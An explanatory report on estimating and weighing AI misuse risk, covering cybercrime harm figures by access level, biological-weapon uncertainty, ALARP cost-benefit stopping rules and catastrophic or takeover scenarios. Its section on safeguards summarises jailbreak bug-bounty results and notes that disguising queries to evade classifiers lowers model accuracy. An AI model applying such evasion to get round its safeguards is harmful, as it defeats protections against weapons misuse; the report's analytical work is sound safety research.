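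The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

Anterola and colleagues take their baseline without AI from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world, and on global spending on cybersecurity. It covers direct losses and the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report. The $500 billion estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals already had access to AI, so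 the baseline may include some harm that AI caused.

Anterola and colleagues divide the total among ten types of attack. One is the scam in which a criminal poses as a company's director or supplier and asks for a payment. They assume 2 million attempts a year, of which 17% succeed, with an average loss of $250,000, for a total of $85 billion. They then suppose that criminals can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, through a public API (a connection that lets anyone's software send requests to the model). In their calculation, this adds 300,000 attempts, or 15%, of which 20% succeed. Those 60,000 additional successes cause $15 billion of harm. The added harm from all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

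The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, so it assumes that the model does not help the criminals behind the original 2 million attempts. If their success rate also rose from 17% to 20%, the added harm from this scam would be $30 billion. However, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI does not help defenders. They calculate that if better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

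Only the $500 billion total and one test of the model's abilities come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses themselves so that the ten types of attack would add up to that total. In their calculation, 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, but they acknowledge that this share follows from how they divided the baseline and is not an independent finding.

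In the test of its abilities, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues use this 60% as the success rate for AI-assisted break-ins at large companies. When they instead multiply estimates for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because so much of the total comes from low-skill crime.

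How a developer releases its model makes a much larger difference. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor for how much of the model's dangerous ability reaches attackers.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
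| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability survives the safeguards, how fast attackers can work with it and how often they escape detection, with an allowance for leaks. When access is limited to vetted customers, the multiplier is higher for sophisticated attackers because government hackers can pose as a legitimate company more easily than amateurs can. All the multipliers are the paper's assumptions, without measurements to support them. The dollar figures are also proportional to the baseline, so uncertainty in the baseline alone means the harm from public API access could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

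### Why biological weapons have no figure

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but don't calculate a number. For cybercrime, researchers can use records of attacks and losses to identify bad estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody has observed how often they are usually attempted, how likely an attempt is to be completed, or how much harm a completed attack would do. Experts can make structured guesses about all three, but they have no comparable record to check those guesses against.

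Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages (planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection) and find no standard test that covers all six. On a test of practical virology knowledge, which is relevant to enhancement, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. An older set of questions about planning has become too easy to distinguish between models.

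In Anthropic's own trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97. Anthropic then judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. A 2024 trial by RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with AI and those made with only the internet.

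Because the formula multiplies the stages together, a model that doubles the chance of getting through planning doubles the chance of a complete attack, however hard the laboratory work remains. Whether an increase from 1 in a million to 2 in a million matters depends on the number of attempts and the harm per attack, and both figures are missing. Anterola and colleagues also think the difficulty of laboratory work may be only a temporary reassurance, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are making some of the physical stages easier.

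### Asking experts for ranges

Anterola and colleagues took the structure of their model from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, but SaferAI's researchers estimate the numbers differently. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and combines the values, producing a spread of possible outcomes. This can support a claim such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

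*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with models that can solve progressively harder test problems. Of the 43 security specialists they approached, nine took part. These specialists made estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. The process took so long that it covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers had a language model play five different security experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

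In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available at the time increased the risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The language model tended to predict smaller effects than they did and gave narrower ranges. Nobody knows the right answers, so the narrower ranges are no reason to trust the model more. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

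The SaferAI method carries the uncertainty about each input through to the result, a step that Anterola and colleagues postponed. But its estimates depend on particular tests, which go out of date quickly. In SaferAI's December 2025 risk models, the best AI could solve about 55% of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because AI systems were solving about 93% of it. The SaferAI researchers had also modelled a hypothetical case in which AI could solve every problem in their tests, and AI systems nearly reached that level on Cybench within seven months.

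### From added harm to prevented harm

Murray and colleagues estimate how much harm could occur if safeguards failed completely, so none of these figures measures the benefit of a safeguard. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because the attackers have beaten the safeguards or because they use a model that anyone can download and modify. They also criticise AI companies for tying safeguards to capability levels without measuring risk, because a company that does this cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

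Finding ΔH, the expected harm that a safeguard removes, requires estimating the harm with and without it. In the figures from Anterola and colleagues, safety filters on the public API would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion a year, a benefit of $28.6 billion. Restricting access to vetted customers after that would prevent another $39 billion. The filter estimate rests on an assumption that filters remove roughly 40% to 55% of the danger, so it is not evidence that they work.

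Most real evidence on how well safeguards work comes from paid testers who try to break them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. They counted an answer as useful if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. The final system had 73% fewer serious jailbreaks per million queries than the old one.

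That does not mean the new system prevents 73% more harm. The testers found thirteen serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the old system and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. Because the new system's rate is based on a single discovery, the true rate could easily be several times higher, perhaps as high as the old system's. If one persistent attacker publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can also use it until the developer blocks it, so making jailbreaks rarer may delay harm more than it prevents it. The amount of protection also depends on the attacker's skill. No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all the questions from the version with a low-compute first classifier, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

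A safeguard can reduce harm even when an attacker gets past it, because the tricks that hide a request from the classifiers also make the model less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When the questions and answers were disguised, its score fell to 32.3% with one trick and 49% with another. A would-be weapon maker who had to use these methods would therefore get worse help. An estimate that counts every jailbreak as a complete failure would miss this benefit.

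The benefit also depends on whether a new safeguard catches what the existing ones miss. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. Pairing two separate classifiers helped only a little, but pairing one of them with a probe helped much more, because the probe tended to make different mistakes. A developer can run this test before adding a second safeguard, even without knowing how much harm an attack would do.

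Nobody can yet combine evidence of how well a safeguard works with an estimate of the harm it guards against. Anthropic thoroughly tested its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the harm from biological weapons. They do estimate the harm from cybercrime, but they assume how much safeguards reduce it. To replace that assumption with evidence, developers would have to measure how often criminals get through customer vetting, beat the filters and escape monitoring, and how many of those they block switch to another company's model. Anterola and colleagues say that some of these data may not be publicly available.

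### False precision and break-even analysis

A risk estimate made by multiplying guesses together can look like a measurement. Quantitative risk assessment can assign probabilities only to failures that someone has listed. Nuclear engineers developed it for systems whose parts they knew, and they could list how each part might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach fits AI poorly, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

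*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and overestimate how likely it is to recur. Murray and colleagues use wide ranges, but concede that these describe uncertainty about the average outcome. Where a few enormous losses account for most of the harm, their method probably underestimates the total. It also assumes that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although easier crimes would presumably attract more criminals.

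Their main reply is that numbers can be proved wrong. Almost any outcome fits a company's claim that its model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if the company predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, it can look for the error in its estimate. Published figures also let experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good argument for cybercrime only up to a point, because some changes are too small to detect. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues calculate is about 14% of their baseline, while the estimate of total losses could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Researchers would have to repeat the same survey each year to detect a change of that size. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because a year without an attack is the expected outcome under nearly every estimate.

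In break-even analysis, the developer calculates how effective a measure would have to be to repay its cost, then judges whether that is plausible. This avoids some of these difficulties because the developer doesn't have to estimate the measure's exact effectiveness. The filter in the earlier example costs £400,000 a year and acts only on the smaller incident, which has an expected harm of £500,000, so it must prevent at least 80% of those incidents to repay its cost. The developer believed it would prevent half, so the filter is not worth its cost unless the expected harm is larger than estimated. If the incident were twice as likely, for example, preventing 40% would be enough.

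Anterola and colleagues also work backwards, but they start from a level of harm and leave out cost. They ask what multiplier would bring the harm from a Mythos-level model down to $1 billion a year, a reference figure borrowed from California's SB 53. They get about 1.5% of the danger from public API access, or about 7% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. An auditor can test a measure against this figure. The ordinary safety filters in their table leave around half the danger of public access, which falls far short on any of the baselines.

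The method works best when the answer stays the same across the range of uncertainty. For example, a hypothetical safeguard against cybercrime that costs $50 million a year would break even by preventing less than 0.1% of $67.9 billion in added harm, or about 0.4% of the harm under the lowest baseline. If tests strongly suggest that the safeguard prevents at least 1%, evaluators can decide without settling the size of the baseline, but they would still have to allow for criminals who switch to another model.

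Whether a safeguard against biological weapons is worth its cost can depend entirely on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and is meant to prevent an attack that would cost £100 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the safeguard breaks even by preventing a tenth of attacks. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only £1 million a year, so even a perfect safeguard would cost ten times what it saved. Two careful experts could disagree by that much, and there is no record of past attacks to show whose estimate is closer.

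## Comparing cost with benefit and finding the stopping point

A developer that has estimated what each mitigation costs and how much harm it prevents can calculate when a stopping rule allows it to stop spending. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on what monetary value the developer assigns to a death, whose costs it counts, which disproportion factor it uses and how it groups the measures.

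### The procedure

In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major accident hazards such as chemical plants and which HSE has since withdrawn, operators had to answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An AI developer can answer the first by listing every further mitigation it could adopt. It can then answer the second by working through the list:

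1. Adopt relevant good practice and check that the risk is not intolerable. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a firm cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. Nor can it use one to avoid good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.
2. For each remaining measure, estimate the yearly cost and the expected harm it would prevent, given the measures already in place. Express both in money.
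3. Divide each cost by its benefit and take the measure with the lowest ratio. Adopt it unless the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor.
4. Recalculate the other ratios, because there is now less harm left to prevent. Repeat until even the best remaining measure exceeds the factor.

The last measure that passes is the stopping point.

In an invented example, misuse of a model causes expected harm of $200 million a year, and the developer is considering five measures. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, and each benefit is what the measure adds when those in the rows above are already in place.

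| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Training the model to refuse | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| B. Classifiers | 15 | 60 | 0.25 | 40 |
| C. Identity checks | 20 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| D. Human review | 45 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| E. Withdrawing a feature | 300 | 14 | 21.4 | 7 |

With a factor of 1, which is equal balancing, the developer stops after the classifiers and leaves $40 million of expected harm. With a factor of 3, it must add identity checks, which leaves $30 million. With a factor of 10, it must also add human review, which leaves $21 million.

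The first two measures remove 80% of the harm for $17 million and would be required under any of these factors, so the choice of factor matters only for the later measures. If refusal training and classifiers were already standard in the industry and HSE accepted them as good practice, the developer would have to adopt them before making any argument about cost, and its calculation would begin with identity checks.

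A measure can also create a new risk. Identity checks, for example, leave the developer holding copies of passports that a thief could steal. HSE tells inspectors to subtract any added risk from the benefit if both risks come from the same hazard. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, as passport theft does, the firm must reduce it separately until it is as low as reasonably practicable. The firm should drop the measure if the new risk, properly controlled, would still be greater than the risk the measure was meant to prevent.

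### Putting prices on harms and costs

Some harms, such as stolen money, are already measured in money. British regulators use standard values for deaths and injuries. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life, and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output, health care and administration. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more counts as £45,600.

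The figure for a death is the total money value of small reductions in many people's risk. If a safeguard lowers the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people, it prevents two deaths a year on average, though nobody knows whose. The developer would enter a benefit of about £4.5 million.

Other bodies use slightly different values. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (UKOPA, 2026), the guide from Britain's onshore pipeline operators, adjusts the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 for inflation, giving about £2.5 million. Ireland's utilities regulator advises at least €3.1 million. These differences rarely matter for AI, where the estimate of harm may be wrong by a factor of ten.

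Which costs are included can matter much more. HSE lets a firm count installation, operation, training, maintenance and lost production, but the firm must subtract any savings from the measure. It cannot raise the total by pricing a more elaborate version than necessary, or count costs to anyone else, including the public.

For AI, that last restriction could change the result. Suppose customers who relied on the feature would bear $240 million of the $300 million cost of withdrawing it. Under HSE's approach, only the developer's $60 million would count, and the ratio would drop from 21.4 to about 4.3. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to withdraw the feature.

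The Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), instead counts costs and benefits to everyone in the UK. That seems better suited to a product whose users bear much of the cost of its safeguards, although a regulator would find a claim about customers' losses harder to check than an invoice. But the guide normally leaves out people abroad, who could be most of the victims when a model with users worldwide causes harm.

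The developer also has to spread one-off costs over the life of the measure. UKOPA typically assumes forty years for a pipeline, but an AI safeguard may be obsolete much sooner. Classifiers that cost $30 million to build and last two years cost $15 million a year, but a developer that assumed forty years would count only $750,000 a year.

For long-lived measures, the analyst discounts later costs and benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. The Treasury's rate is 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but only 1.5% for effects on life and health. At 1.5%, preventing a death thirty years from now counts for 64% as much as preventing one today, compared with 36% at the standard rate. Discounting makes little difference to the comparison for a classifier that the developer will replace next year.

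Some harms, such as a loss of privacy or unfair treatment by a hiring system, have no accepted price. The Treasury tells officials to describe effects they cannot put a value on, and it warns against rejecting a proposal just because its ratio of benefit to cost falls below a fixed number. A disproportion factor is one such number. If the developer counts only the harms that have a price, a measure that protects privacy will look worse than it is. This is one good reason for HSE's rule that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument in an ALARP decision.

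### Choosing the disproportion factor

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, so the numbers in use come from regulators and industry. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from the factors HSE proposed in its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, which HSE dates to 1987. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's inspectors of hazardous industrial sites use similar rules of thumb. The withdrawn guidance on major hazards suggested a factor rising from 1 just above the broadly acceptable zone to perhaps 10 at the edge of the intolerable zone, but described how it rises in between as "still unclear".

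HSE gives an example of how to calculate a budget from a factor. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to ten times that amount, about £93,000, to eliminate the risk. An owner that wants to spend less has to justify a smaller factor.

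UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own. According to the same guide, the Irish regulator never lets a firm reject a measure with a cost-to-benefit ratio below 2, and requires a robust justification for rejecting one with a ratio below 10. In the example, an AI developer following UKOPA's default would have to pay for human review, while one using HSE's factor of 2 for low public risks would stop after identity checks.

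Raising the factor from 1 to 10 makes the developer spend another $65 million a year to prevent another $19 million of harm. If the estimates are right, that is a net loss of $46 million a year, and the money might have prevented more harm elsewhere. The loss is worth accepting only to guard against having underestimated the harm, or if people place more weight on avoiding the harm than the standard prices reflect.

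#### Kotre's formula

Kotre (2022), in *Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection*, proposed a formula to fill the gap in HSE's guidance. If F is one person's yearly risk of death, the disproportion factor D is

D = 4.5 log₁₀F + 28 for members of the public, and

D = 3 log₁₀F + 19 for workers.

Both formulas give a factor of 1 at a risk of 1 in a million, the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable zone. They give a factor of 10 at the edge of the intolerable zone, which is 1 in 10,000 for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Between those points, each tenfold increase in risk adds 4.5 to the public's factor and 3 to the workers' factor. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the factor is 5.5 for the public and 4 for workers.

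Kotre took the end points from HSE's guidance and the logarithmic scale from other researchers' earlier proposals. One of those proposals starts the factor at 3 for the public, and another starts it at 2 for offshore workers. Kotre acknowledges that the formulas have no legal status, and their precision comes from choosing a straight line between two suggested values. Even so, a published formula prevents a developer from picking its factor after seeing which measures it would have to buy.

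For AI, the result depends heavily on how many people share the risk. Suppose all the harm in the example is deaths, valued at $3 million each, so misuse kills about 67 people a year.

| People who share the risk equally | Yearly risk to each | Factor for the public | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 67 in a million | 9.2 | Human review |
| 10 million | 6.7 in a million | 4.7 | Identity checks |
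| 100 million | 0.67 in a million | 1 (the formula's minimum) | Classifiers |

The expected number of deaths is the same in every row, but the developer can stop sooner when the risk is spread over more people. This is partly justified, because a person who faces a high risk has a stronger claim to protection. But it works badly for a widely used AI model, whose developer could face the lowest factor while causing many deaths. HSE holds that the factor should also reflect the number of people who could die at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. Kotre's formulas leave this out because the hospital risks are small individual chances of a later cancer.

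It is also unclear whether the developer should calculate the factor once or recalculate it after each measure. In the second row, refusal training and classifiers would cut the risk to about 1.3 in a million, for which the formula gives a factor of 1.6. Identity checks, with a ratio of 2, would then fail. HSE links the factor to the initial level of risk, which favours calculating it once. But it also tells inspectors to compare options with the present situation, which changes whenever a firm adds a measure. Calculating it once seems safer, because a developer could otherwise lower its own factor by introducing measures in stages.

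In the hospital calculations, Kotre bases the factor on the risk that a measure removes, which can be much less than the total risk. Removing nearly all the radiation exposure of ten heart specialists or radiologists would justify spending only about £300 a year, because their doses are already low. Replacing older CT scanners across the UK would justify spending up to £22.6 million per scanner, when the actual price is £0.5 million to £1 million. Each person gains very little from a new scanner, but the population was 66.8 million. Population size therefore affects the result by increasing the total benefit, though it does not raise the factor.

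### Errors that move the stopping point

A developer can have accurate figures for every measure and still stop in the wrong place if it judges the measures only by their combined total. Together, the five measures in the example cost $382 million and prevent $193 million of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 2. With a factor of 3, which allows costs of up to three times the harm prevented, the whole package passes. That includes the withdrawal of the feature, which costs $300 million to prevent $14 million of harm. The withdrawal passes only because refusal training and classifiers prevent so much harm for their cost that the overall ratio stays below 3.

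Bundling can also lead a developer to reject a measure it ought to adopt. Once identity checks are in place, human review and withdrawing the feature together cost $345 million and prevent $23 million of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 15. A developer using a factor of 10 could reject the pair, even though human review easily passes on its own. The National Coal Board did something similar in *Edwards* when it priced the lining of every road in every mine.

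Britain's rail regulator, ORR, requires a firm to take a precaution on a piece of equipment if the cost is proportionate to the harm it could prevent, however many similar pieces the firm owns. Otherwise, a large company could cite its total bill to avoid a precaution that a small company would have to take.

Comparing a safety measure only with the starting position can hide how little it adds over a cheaper option. In a fictional example from UKOPA's guide, protective slabs over 300 metres of pipeline would cost £9,375 a year, about 10.1 times their benefit. Replacing the same stretch with thicker pipe would cost £25,000 a year, or 24.9 times its benefit. UKOPA measures both against the existing pipeline, as HSE advises. But the thicker pipe prevents only slightly more harm than the slabs, so choosing it over them would cost another £15,625 a year, about 198 times the extra benefit. The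 thicker pipe fails UKOPA's test even at the lower ratio of 24.9.

Some measures depend on each other. Keeping logs of conversations prevents little harm if nobody reads them, and nobody can review logs the company has not kept. Each could fail a cost-benefit test on its own, so the developer should treat them as one measure.

When measures overlap, the order in which the developer assesses them can change which ones it adopts. If the developer considers human review before identity checks, review prevents $12 million of harm instead of $9 million, because it catches some people whom the identity checks would have stopped. Its cost is then 3.75 times its benefit instead of 5 times, so with a factor of 4 the developer would adopt it. Identity checks would then prevent another $7 million of harm at a ratio of about 2.9, so the developer would adopt them too. If the developer started with identity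 checks, it would adopt them and reject human review.

Starting with the lowest ratio avoids this ambiguity in the example and achieves the first reductions in harm at the lowest cost. A developer that uses another order should explain why, because it could otherwise try several orders and report the one it liked best.

The largest error in the example comes from the baseline estimate of harm. If the true harm is ten times the estimate, every measure prevents ten times as much harm, so every ratio falls to a tenth of its original value. The ratios rise tenfold if the true harm is only a tenth of the estimate. The table gives the correct stopping point in each case.

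| True expected harm per year | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | A. Refusal training | B. Classifiers | B. Classifiers |
| $200 million (the estimate) | B. Classifiers | C. Identity checks | D. Human review |
| $2 billion | D. Human review | E. Withdrawing the feature | E. Withdrawing the feature |

The range for global cybercrime losses is narrower than this, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, with a central estimate of $500 billion. The uncertainty is much greater for biological weapons. In such cases, the choice between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10 may matter less than the choice of baseline.

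Refusal training passes in every cell of the table, so the developer can adopt it without resolving either argument. For the other measures, the developer can run a break-even analysis with the disproportion factor included. With a factor of 3, human review passes if it prevents at least $15 million of harm a year. The developer estimates that it prevents $9 million, so the estimate would have to be two-thirds higher for human review to pass.

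HSE applies a similar test when a firm refuses a measure. The inputs to a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty, HSE does not find the calculation compelling, unless the firm has already used the most cautious values. With a disproportion factor of 3, the ratio for human review is only 1.7 times that factor, so the developer could not confidently reject human review. The ratio for withdrawing the feature is about seven times the disproportion factor, which would support a refusal if the inputs were uncertain by a factor of three, but not by a factor of ten.

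### Weld inspection, a more manageable case

The calculation is easier for a model that does one job. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) examined whether an AI model should replace human inspectors in reading radiographs (X-ray-like images) of welds. The team, which included HSE staff, trained an image classifier to recognise sound welds and three defects: cracks, pores and "lack of penetration", where metal is missing from the joint. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It passed nine defective welds as sound, reported defects in five sound welds and once mistook one type of defect for another.

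The paper defines model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each true condition of a weld, this is the sum of each output's probability multiplied by the cost of the decision that follows. The paper assumes that a human inspection costs £350 and a repair £500 to £3,000. If a missed lack of penetration leads to weld failure, the cost is around £50,000 in about three-quarters of cases and averages £240,000 in the rest. A missed crack costs half as much, and missed pores a tenth as much.

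The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and failures, for human inspection, the model alone, and a hybrid in which a human checks the weld whenever the model reports a crack or a lack of penetration.

| True condition of the weld | Human inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
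| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because it avoids most unnecessary repairs. The human inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, partly because Di Francesco and colleagues assume the inspector never makes a mistake. They accept that this is unrealistic but chose it as the hardest standard for the model to beat. Across a whole project, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound, if the three defects are equally common.

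The model recognised all 60 test images with a lack of penetration, but 60 successes can't rule out a future miss, so the statistical method still gives a probability of about 1 in 64 that the model will pass such a weld as sound. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, this adds about £1,500 per image, which is why the model alone costs so much more than the human in the last row.

The researchers then ask when to stop testing. More tests have value only if their results might change the company's choice of inspection method. For 100 images of welds with a lack of penetration, they calculate that removing all uncertainty about the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107. A real test would leave some uncertainty, so it would be worth less. For sound welds, they expect no benefit from further testing because it would not change the choice.

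Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk has reached ALARP when further verification costs more than it saves. This rule weighs costs and benefits equally, with a disproportion factor of 1, rather than applying the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*. The method could use a higher factor, but someone would still have to choose it and separate the safety benefits from savings on repairs.

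The weld model is easier to assess than a general-purpose model. It has four possible outputs, each of which leads to a known decision. Inspectors can establish the true condition of a test weld, and the company can price a repair and compare the model with an existing method. Because a weld does not change its appearance to fool the classifier, the error rate in testing is a reasonable guide to the error rate in use if the test images resemble those from real projects. Even so, the researchers warn that conditions can drift and invalidate the original assessment.

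A general-purpose model can produce any text, and the same answer may help a student or a criminal. People who want to misuse it search for the rare inputs that make it fail, so its average error rate is a poor predictor of how often they will succeed. A developer could still apply the method to parts of the system that make a fixed choice, such as a classifier that blocks or allows requests. It could measure the classifier's mistakes on labelled examples and estimate the cost of a wrong refusal. But it would also need to estimate the cost of allowing a dangerous request, and nobody has a reliable estimate for requests involving biological weapons.

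## When the harm could be catastrophic

The calculations so far have used a finite value for every harm. Some people who build or study AI fear that it could kill everyone. If that counts as an infinite loss, any measure that lowers its probability at all has an infinite benefit. Under a cost-benefit rule, the developer would then have to adopt every such measure, whatever it cost, and would never reach a stopping point.

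A developer that treats extinction as an infinite loss cannot rank safety measures by their cost-to-benefit ratios. Suppose one safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 100, while another costs $1 billion and cuts it by 1 in a billion. The first is clearly the better purchase, but both have an infinite benefit and therefore a ratio of zero. The developer could instead decide which to buy first by comparing how much each reduces the probability per dollar, but it would still need another way to decide when it had spent enough.

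An infinite benefit from AI can justify accepting almost any risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future without AI takeover to one in which AI runs the whole economy. They point out that if nobody discounts the future, endless human survival has infinite value, so any path that ends in extinction is worse. But they also consider a planner with little aversion to risk who discounts the future by 1% a year. If a safe AI would make consumption grow by 5% a year for ever, building it has infinite value to this planner, who would go ahead unless immediate extinction were certain.

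### Whether ALARP helps

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) advises AI developers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. It suggests, without a supporting calculation, that ALARP eases this difficulty, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

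Taken literally, ALARP makes the difficulty worse. No finite cost can exceed an infinite benefit, let alone exceed it by a disproportion factor of three or ten. Lord Justice Tucker also said in *Edwards* that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, which is another reason for the developer to spend more.

Feakins and colleagues may be thinking of how people use ALARP in practice, where a manager often decides without figures that more effort would achieve too little. Most firms can also rely on relevant good practice, but that comes from experience with accidents and near misses, and nobody has experience of preventing extinction by AI. A manager who stops anyway is making a personal judgement about what is enough. ALARP requires the manager to defend that judgement but gives no way to reach it when the loss is unlimited.

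### The dismal theorem and a finite value per life

Expected harm can be infinite even if every possible disaster has a finite size. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. He assumed people know too little about the worst outcomes to rule them out, so probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. He also assumed each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, and there is no upper limit on what people should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

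A simpler invented example shows how a sum of finite harms can grow without end. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that costs £1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that costs £10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that costs £100 billion, and so on. Each size of disaster adds £10 million to the expected harm, so if there is no largest size, the total has no limit. If the probabilities instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would level off at about £11 million.

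Other economists, including William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions about the tail and the value of consumption near zero. The usual fix is to cap the loss by giving each life a finite value. American agencies use about $10 million per life, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion would then repay its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse it only if it lowered the probability by less than 1 in 800 million.

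The cap gives the rule a stopping point, but a developer may be unable to find it. No test of an AI model could show whether a safeguard lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. Using a tenth of the American value, to reflect lower incomes elsewhere, would raise the figure only to 1 in 8 million. The price is also meant for small risks to individuals, so applying it to the death of everyone goes far beyond its purpose. It covers only people alive now, and counting all future people at the same value, without discounting, could make the loss unlimited again.

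### What a society would pay

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a society should spend by starting with one American. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment would protect all the person's remaining years. Spread over the ten to twenty years before the risk arrives, the $100,000 comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. This figure doesn't account for whether the spending would reduce the risk.

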